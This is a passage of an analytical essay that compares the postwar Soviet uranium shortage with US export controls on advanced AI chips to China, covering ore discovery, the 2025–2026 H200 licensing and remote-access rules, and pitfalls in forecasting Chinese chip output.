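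The A reactor might have been less affected. Refiners had 355 tonnes by the end of 1947, so they could have lost a quarter and still had more than 196. The length of the delay therefore depends on how much the builders needed F-1. According to Shamberg, experiments there determined the size and operating conditions of the production reactors. The test might have slipped by a year if the builders had waited for those results, or by only a few months if Beria had made them proceed from the American data. Kurchatov's estimate that the captured oxide saved a year is believable, but it seems nearer the upper end of that range.

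### If the West had held the Ore Mountains

Keeping the Saxon and Bohemian mines from the Soviet Union would have been far harder than removing some barrels of uranium. American troops would have had to stay in western Saxony and Thuringia, take the mining district around Aue and cross the demarcation line to Jáchymov. Washington would have had to break the agreement on occupation zones, which it was relying on for its own sector of Berlin. It would also have had to keep the Czechoslovak government from selling ore to Moscow.

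Even so, the first bomb would hardly have been delayed. With the captured oxide and its own mines, the Soviet Union would have had at least 256 tonnes of uranium by the end of 1947, and F-1 would have started on the same day. The A reactor would have had enough uranium for its load, but little to spare, especially if refiners lost a quarter of the supply.

After that, losing the Ore Mountains mines would have limited Soviet bomb production. East Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied about 70 per cent of the Soviet Union's mined uranium between 1946 and 1950. Between 1950 and 1952 Soviet engineers added three more reactors at the same complex, each three times as powerful as the first, and they would have struggled to fuel them without ore from the Ore Mountains. If the West had controlled these mines, the Soviet Union would still have tested a bomb in 1949 or soon after, but it would have had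 a smaller arsenal in the early 1950s.

The Soviet bomb would have been seriously delayed only if the country had lost both the captured oxide and the Ore Mountains. The total output of its own mines passed 196 tonnes in the autumn of 1948, or in the spring of 1949 if refiners lost a quarter of the uranium. Making the metal would have taken several more months, so the A reactor would have started about a year late, and the bomb would have come in late 1950 or 1951. On Medvedev's lower estimate of the mines' output, the delay would have been two years or a little more. These estimates assume that Stalin would not have responded by sending more prisoners and machines to the Central Asian mines, though he surely would have.

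These calculations estimate how much worse the shortage could have been. None of these historians estimates how much earlier the Soviet Union would have had the bomb with plenty of uranium. Stalin gave the project top priority in August 1945, and the F-1 reactor started up sixteen months later. Building the reactor and making its graphite would have taken some of that time anyway, so the shortage can hardly have delayed the project by more than a year after Hiroshima. A wartime project with 50 tonnes of uranium might have built a reactor sooner, but before 1945 it also lacked pure graphite and most of its staff. The evidence supports a delay of perhaps a year, not the 15 or 20 years that Groves expected.

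### How the Soviet Union found more ore

Soviet managers initially ended the shortage by mining more low-grade ore. Between 1946 and 1950, Combine No. 6 increased the ore it mined from 18,000 tonnes to 588,400 and its uranium output from 7 tonnes to 258. Its ore was no richer in 1951 than in 1946. Deliveries from Eastern Europe grew from 60 tonnes to 1,623 between 1946 and 1950. Ichikawa writes that by 1953 Soviet mines were producing 28 times as much as in 1946 and deliveries from Eastern Europe had grown 90-fold. The 90-fold figure may rest on a smaller starting amount, because 90 times 60 tonnes would be 5,400 tonnes, more than three times the 1950 total.

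These increases were expensive. In 1951 alone, Wismut's cost per kilogram of uranium rose from 395 to 450 roubles, and Soviet planners kept asking for more uranium. Wismut's only customer was the Soviet state, so it did not have to find a buyer willing to pay the higher price, as a private company would have.

Reserves also grow when demand rises, because they count only ore that somebody has paid to find and sample. A mining company drills far enough ahead to keep its mills busy for some years and then stops, since proving ore that it will not sell for decades ties up money. When a new buyer offers to take everything, the company drills further, and rock it used to throw away counts as ore. The buyer may also pay for better instruments. An estimate made before that buyer arrives will therefore be too low, even if the geologists were careful.

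The Soviet figures follow this pattern. In January 1947 officials estimated the country's reserves at about 1,400 tonnes, but by the early 1960s geologists expected about 265,000. In 1970 alone the Soviet Union produced 17,500 tonnes, more than twelve times the 1947 estimate.

Much of the difference came from Central Asian deposits that geologists found from the air. They discovered Kurdai in 1951 and Melovoe, on the Caspian side of Kazakhstan, in 1954. Melovoe was one of only three deposits in the Soviet Union with more than 20,000 tonnes. Another was Uchkuduk in Uzbekistan, where development began in 1958 and mining in 1963.

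The aerial surveys that found the big deposits began only after the first test, and the deposits then took five to ten years to develop, so the first bomb used none of their ore. The scarcity premise was therefore wrong about 1949 and about the 1950s and 1960s for different reasons. The first bomb depended on captured oxide, old silver mines and a large number of prisoners, while the later arsenal depended on a search that nobody had attempted before the war.

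Even where the search was funded, it could disappoint. In southern Kazakhstan in the late 1950s, reserves turned out far smaller than geologists had forecast. Engineers also needed new methods. In 1956 they tried pumping an alkaline solution into a buried ore layer to dissolve the uranium in place, which would have avoided digging a mine. The attempt failed because they had no compact material, such as an ion-exchange resin, to extract the uranium from the solution. Research on the resins started in 1961, and mines began using them widely in 1965. Meanwhile, although the official standard was 0.2 per cent oxide, mills were accepting ore with a tenth of that.

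### America's own shortage

The United States was also short of uranium after the war. It had secured ore from the Congo, but Britain now took half of the new deliveries. In January 1948 American negotiators persuaded the British to give up their share of the Congo's output for 1948 and 1949 in exchange for a limited amount of technical information. American mills produced only about 160 tonnes of uranium oxide in 1949, which contained less uranium than Combine No. 6 extracted that year from far poorer ore.

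In April 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission began offering incentives to find more uranium. It guaranteed a ten-year minimum price of $3.50 a pound for the uranium oxide in high-grade ore, about twice what Groves's office had been paying, and offered a $10,000 bonus for discovering a new high-grade deposit. Prospectors found hardly any ore that rich, but they found a great deal of low-grade ore because the Commission also published a separate price list for the carnotite of the Colorado Plateau, which it made more generous in 1951. The Commission also built roads to remote claims and drilled exploratory holes at its own expense.

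Thousands of amateurs bought Geiger counters and went to Utah and Colorado. In 1952 Charles Steen, an unemployed geologist, found a large deposit near Moab, Utah. In New Mexico the Anaconda mining company found the Jackpile deposit in 1951 by flying over it with a radiation detector. By 1960 American mills produced about 16,000 tonnes of uranium oxide a year, a hundred times as much as in 1949 and well over the Manhattan Project's total from all sources.

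South Africa took longer, as Groves had expected when he classed its gold ores as lower-grade deposits. Its first full-scale uranium plant opened in 1952, and by 1959 the country was producing about 5,000 tonnes of uranium a year. The rock had already been mined and crushed for its gold, so the uranium plants only had to treat what was left.

The change was greatest in Canada. In the late 1940s its government let private prospectors search for uranium again and guaranteed them a price. In 1953 they found the deposits around Elliot Lake, in Ontario, far from the old mine at Great Bear Lake. The ore there held about 0.1 per cent oxide, not much richer than the ore that Soviet prisoners were digging in Central Asia. In 1959 Canada produced about 12,000 tonnes of uranium, most of it from Elliot Lake. That November the United States announced that it would not take up its options to buy more Canadian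 uranium, because it already had more than it needed.

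## How far the uranium case applies to controls on AI chips

The United States once tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union, but by the end of the 1950s it had more than it wanted. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and of the equipment for making them. Both supporters and opponents of these controls often compare the chips with uranium.

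### The chip argument in five premises

The case for the controls is that advanced chips are a chokepoint, meaning a stage of supply that a rival needs and cannot readily replace, and that one alliance can close. Set out like the argument of the 1940s, it runs:

1. The most capable AI needs vast computing power, and nothing else will do in its place.
2. Computing on that scale needs advanced chips, and very few companies can make them or the machines that produce them.
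3. The United States and its allies can control what those companies sell.
4. China cannot make enough of these chips and cannot get enough of them elsewhere.
5. Without them, China will stay behind for long enough to matter.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the fullest defence in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that governments can control computing power more easily than data or algorithms. A large training run needs thousands of chips, in data centres that draw enough electricity for outsiders to notice. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed.

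The supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Nvidia, an American company, designed more than 90 per cent of data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

The premise about computing power is weaker than its counterpart for uranium. There was a limit to how much a bomb designer could get from each tonne of uranium, but it is less clear how far an AI company could make up for a lack of chips with better methods. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used on a model and its scores on standard tests. The correlation doesn't settle the question, because later models usually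 have better algorithms and data as well as more computing power.

### Who compares chips with uranium

Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to comparing AI chips with uranium. Miners extract uranium, and enrichment plants turn it into reactor fuel or bomb material. In the same way, factories make chips, and data centres use them to train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both leave traces that inspectors can follow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) repeats the comparison and proposes that the allies keep a "chokehold on compute", which they could later use to back an international AI agency. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report (1946) similarly treated the rarity of rich ore as a help to international control.

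In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues concede that a chip is more like a centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself. Uranium ore occurs naturally in many countries, including the former Soviet Union, but enrichment plants and chip factories have to be built. Sastry and colleagues note that later efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on enrichment capacity. If advanced chips resemble centrifuges, the failure of the scarcity premise doesn't show that chip controls will fail too.

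Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They aim these controls mainly at terrorists and small hostile states. To restrain China, they rely mostly on the threat that each great power could sabotage the other's AI projects. Their claim that states which secured uranium could limit the spread of destructive capabilities fits the 1940s poorly, because the Combined Development Trust secured nearly all the rich ore and the Soviet Union still built a bomb.

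Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake about uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that governments cannot withhold any AI input the way they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium, because nuclear technology depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". This is close to the scarcity premise, but enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce mainly because the plants that make them are hard to build. Advanced chips are scarce for much the same reason.

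The article's other objections are stronger. It argues that the allied lead in chipmaking is temporary, that controls encourage substitutes and so only buy time, and that a bomb matters the moment a country has one, whereas slightly worse AI is still useful. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts that bombs and AI models both need finite physical inputs but argues that the important similarities end there, since AI has no sharp division between civil and military programmes.

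Models also differ from bombs because they can be copied. Soviet spies could steal bomb designs but not uranium. A spy who steals a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, gets the product of all the computing power used to train it. The recipient needs far fewer chips to run the model than its makers needed to train it. Sastry and colleagues consider this a significant limit of the analogy.

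Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons. Jensen Huang, as Nvidia's chief executive, called such comparisons stupid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. They disagree about how dangerous the chips are, but settling that would not show whether a government can keep them from a rival. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, found that authors use the nuclear comparison for several purposes that don't depend on the two technologies being alike. Looking for past mistakes that forecasters might repeat, for example, requires only a partial likeness.

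### Finding ore and making chips

Soviet managers ended their ore shortage largely by putting more people to work. Groves had conceded that forced workers could do plain physical work, which included uranium mining. Adding such workers would do little for chip production. ASML's EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and a chipmaker also needs skilled engineers to get good chips out of them.

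The chip argument therefore looks less like the scarcity premise than like Groves's other reason for expecting a long monopoly, that Soviet industry could not build the plants. He was wrong about that as well. But Soviet engineers needed to make a few kilograms of plutonium once, by methods that spies had described to them, whereas a Chinese chipmaker has to produce large numbers of chips every year and keep improving them. Much of the skill this requires is held by people who work at TSMC, ASML and their suppliers.

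Control of chips is also more complete than control of ore was. In 1945 about two-thirds of the large low-grade deposits in Groves's estimate lay outside the Trust's reach. Sastry and colleagues point out that some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while each item on the international list of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Still, market shares measure who sells chips today, just as Groves's 97 per cent measured who was producing uranium in 1945. Before Washington tightened its controls, Nvidia held about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced chips, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Chinese chip designers had few customers at home until the controls created demand for their chips, much as prospectors had few buyers for uranium before the war. Sastry and colleagues warned that cutting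 off sales would strengthen China's incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, though they thought building one would be "incredibly challenging".

### What older chips can do

The Soviet Union got the same uranium from poor ore as it would have from rich ore, but had to dig far more. Similarly, older chips do the same arithmetic as newer ones, only more slowly, and training a model on slower chips doesn't make the model worse. If an old chip runs at a quarter of the speed of a new one, a company needs at least four times as many to do the same work in the same time, plus the buildings and electricity to run them.

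It will probably need more than four times as many, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results and slow links delay the whole run. The Chinese company DeepSeek had this problem with Nvidia's H800, which it could buy legally but which had restricted bandwidth. According to ICLE, an American centre for law and economics, DeepSeek programmed 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic between chips. That loss of about 15 per cent is small compared with the 44 per cent of the uranium that Soviet mills failed to recover. But the H800 was otherwise a modern chip, and a company linking much older chips would lose more.

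The extra expense also lasts longer than it did with ore. Poor ore costs more to process, but only once, while slow chips use extra electricity for as long as they run. Running models for customers takes more computing than training them. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate that running models makes up 90 per cent of AI work on the company's cloud service. A government might accept the extra expense to train one model for its army but not to run models across a whole economy.

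### A fixed load and a growing one

The first two Soviet reactors needed a fixed amount of uranium, and nothing the Americans did between 1945 and 1949 increased that amount. By contrast, the computing power used in the largest AI training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, according to Sastry and colleagues.

They estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. They assume that training runs on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, and uses 30 per cent of that speed. GPT-4 would then have needed about 19 million chip-hours, or about 8,700 H100s for 90 days. At their rental price of $5.60 per chip-hour, that costs about $105 million. They give $100 million as the least a buyer would pay for 10²⁶ operations, but by their own figures that run would cost about $520 million.

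If the doubling continued for three and a half years after GPT-4, the largest training run in late 2026 would take 128 times as much computing, or about 1.1 million H100s for 90 days. This is an extrapolation, and the real figure may be quite different, but it shows why a rising requirement favours whoever controls the supply. The 8,700 chips that could train a model to match the best of 2023 would be less than 1 per cent of the number needed to train the best model of 2026.

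By contrast, any given capability gets cheaper to reach over time. Sastry and colleagues expect better chips and algorithms to bring each capability within reach of poorer developers, so that controls affect when others get it more than whether they do. If the computing needed to match GPT-4 halved every year, about 270 of the same chips would be enough after five years. So the controls may keep a rival from having the best AI at a given moment, but they will do less to stop it from eventually reaching a particular dangerous capability.

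Anthropic's case for the controls depends on timing. It estimates that powerful AI may emerge by 2027 and that the first nation to develop it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, so it wants strict controls now, while Chinese chips are inferior. If Anthropic is right about both the date and the advantage, the controls don't have to last for decades. If powerful AI arrives later, or gives the first nation to develop it only a modest lead, the controls have to last much longer, and China has more time to build its own chip industry.

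### Licensed chips

The Soviet Union got much of its uranium from land it occupied, including the old silver mines of Saxony. The nearest equivalent today would be a Chinese seizure of Taiwan and its chip factories. The factories would be less useful than the mines were, because they depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers and would probably soon stop working without them. China has had easier ways to get chips, including through a decision by the US government.

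In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was then roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). In January 2026 a new rule replaced the presumption of refusal for licences with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers, a US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff.

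Some American officials hoped that selling China the H200 would slow its drive to make its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. This is the opposite of preclusive buying, in which a country buys up a material to keep a rival from getting it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) made figures for the policy's first six months public on 19 November 2026. Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000. Tencent was cleared to buy 150,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Alibaba was cleared to buy 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech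 giants* (2026).

The records mark these permissions "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Khaleej Times reported that in May about ten Chinese firms had clearance but none had received a chip. Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October. That figure covers the H200's whole chip family, as Financial Express points out, although Business Today treats it as revenue from the H200 alone.

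About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not let them into mainland China. Dividing $2.4 billion by that number gives $4,000 a chip, far below the price of such a processor, so Nvidia can't have counted most of them as sales in that quarter. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. A Georgetown University researcher said that China had largely refused deliveries even before that, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

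The table converts the chip numbers into computing power using the assumptions of Sastry and colleagues. It counts every chip as an H100 or H200, which have the same speed on the official American measure. The threshold in the top row comes from a rule on rented computing that took effect on 19 November.

| Chips | What the number refers to | Operations in 90 days | GPT-4 training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
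| 750 | Threshold for rented computing | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | Received by each of several Chinese internet firms | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |
| 75,000 | Approved for Alibaba | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 9 |
| 600,000 | Held in Hong Kong | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 69 |
| 879,000 | All approvals, December 2025 to May 2026 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 100 |

The larger totals would be split among many buyers, so no company could use all the chips in one training run. Even so, a single firm with 10,000 chips could repeat GPT-4's training in under three months. The chips in Hong Kong would have greatly expanded what Chinese companies could do. But Beijing was keeping them out, whereas the Soviet Union never turned away uranium ore of any quality.

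### Rented and smuggled chips

A Chinese company can also rent time on chips abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule a significant exception to that guidance.

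Suppliers now need a licence for chips they know will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also cover chips that a foreign data centre already owns if it starts using them for Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

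Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The government now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

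The rule may not survive in this form. WilmerHale notes that the bureau earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act alone. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

Rented computing may have been a bigger source than licensed chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion over the next year, while licensed sales to China at the autumn rate would come to less than $10 billion a year. The forecast is a guess, and it may include sales that the five newly restricted countries would lose for other reasons. Kress said that the rule would not reduce Nvidia's revenue, because other customers were waiting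 for its newest chips. Denying uranium to the Soviet Union cost the Trust money, but Nvidia can sell the withheld chips elsewhere as long as other customers are waiting.

Smugglers supply China with an unknown number of advanced chips. AI Frontiers mentions reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into the country, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. Chips that Chinese firms bought legally before the rules tightened also remain in use, as the German uranium oxide did at Elektrostal. Unlike the oxide, these chips lose value as newer ones arrive.

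### What Chinese factories can make

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes 7-nanometre-class chips, an industry label for a fairly advanced generation, without EUV machines. Sastry and colleagues mention a claim that makers could produce high-end chips with other equipment at a significant loss of efficiency, much as a country can get uranium from poor ore. According to ICLE, the controls held SMIC's 7-nanometre output to the "low tens of thousands" of wafers a month, instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned. A wafer is a silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips. The estimate dates from after DeepSeek's work with the H800, and output may have risen since.

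It is as hard to estimate AI chip output from wafer output as it was to estimate bomb numbers from ore reserves. A standard wafer has room for about 75 chips of 700 square millimetres, roughly the size of a large AI processor. Suppose SMIC makes 20,000 wafers a month. It would produce 360,000 working AI chips a year if a tenth of the wafers went to AI chips and one chip in five worked, but 4.5 million if half the wafers went to AI chips and half the chips worked.

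A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. The American rules control this memory too, and almost all of it has come from two South Korean companies and one American one. A factory with plenty of working processors but too little memory resembles the Soviet programme as an American analyst imagined it in July 1949, with uranium in stock but no heavy water. Anyone forecasting Chinese output has to estimate how many working processors the wafers will yield and how many the available memory can equip, then take the smaller number.

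Huawei's Ascend 910C was the best-known Chinese AI chip at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware described it at the time as behind Nvidia's chips in absolute performance but increasingly serviceable, and said its manufacturers were improving their yields. Anthropic concedes that the newest Chinese chips are nominally competitive in raw computing speed, though it considers them inferior overall. China therefore had usable chips, but it was less clear how many it could make.

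### Why the gap between models does not measure the controls

No Chinese AI company has yet had to work without American chips. They have used legal H800s, older stock, rented machines abroad and smuggled chips. Commentators often judge the controls by how far Chinese models trail American ones, and take a small gap as evidence that the controls failed. But a good Chinese model may be evidence only that the controls leaked, which leaves open whether chips matter.

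Chinese engineers can also learn from published research and from models that American companies release, which would narrow the gap even if the controls worked perfectly. The controls take time to affect new models, because a model that appears in late 2026 depends on chips that its makers obtained months or years earlier. The rule on rented computing could not have affected any model already on the market when it took effect.

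Comparing the best models also leaves out how many people each country can serve. *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular open-source family in the world. Many of Qwen's users are Western companies that run the models on American chips, so its popularity is some evidence of quality and price but very little evidence of how much computing power China has.

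The effect of the chip controls depends on how large the gap between American and Chinese AI would have been without them, which nobody can observe. Similarly, the date of the Soviet test does not show how long the ore shortage delayed the bomb. An estimate of the controls' effect would start with how many chips each Chinese laboratory could use in a given month and where those chips came from.

### Errors that could recur

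A rival may be able to produce more than it does today. An analyst who counts SMIC's current wafers and assumes that China will stay at that level would repeat the mistake American analysts made with the Saxon mines. Better evidence of future output would be the share of working chips from each wafer, purchases of chipmaking tools and spare parts, and new factories with the power connections to run them.

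A Chinese EUV machine could start working unnoticed, as the F-1 reactor did. A laboratory with a working prototype would have every reason to keep it secret, so the machine's first public appearance would be a poor starting point for estimating when China could produce chips with it. Orders for special mirrors and lasers might reveal it earlier. But a prototype could still be years from producing chips in quantity, and an analyst who ignored those years would expect the chips too soon.

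Analysts could also explain away evidence that contradicts their estimate, as their predecessors did with the calcium from Bitterfeld. Beijing's refusal of the H200 may be such evidence, since a country badly short of chips seems unlikely to leave 600,000 of them in Hong Kong. China may have had more chips of its own than outsiders thought, but it may also have accepted a shortage to guarantee customers for Chinese makers, or been bargaining. The shortage is probably real if Chinese companies keep paying high prices for smuggled chips and rented computing, but if they lose interest in both, Chinese production is probably larger than estimated.

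A forecaster who dismisses Chinese chip factories because they lose money, or data centres full of slow chips because they waste electricity, is judging by cost, as Groves did with Soviet ore. If Beijing keeps paying subsidies for years despite the losses, that would show it is not judging by cost.

The Soviet bomb can also make chip controls look less effective than they may be. Chatham House writes that "any single point of control will be circumvented", and the Soviet test of August 1949 seems to support this. But the amount of computing that a leading AI company needs has kept growing, whereas the uranium load of the first Soviet reactors did not. If the largest Chinese training runs fall further behind the largest American ones each year, even with every workaround in use, the controls are having more effect than critics expect. Estimates of the size of those runs, based on chip numbers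 and electricity use, would show this sooner than models' test scores, because better algorithms can hide a shortage of chips for a while.
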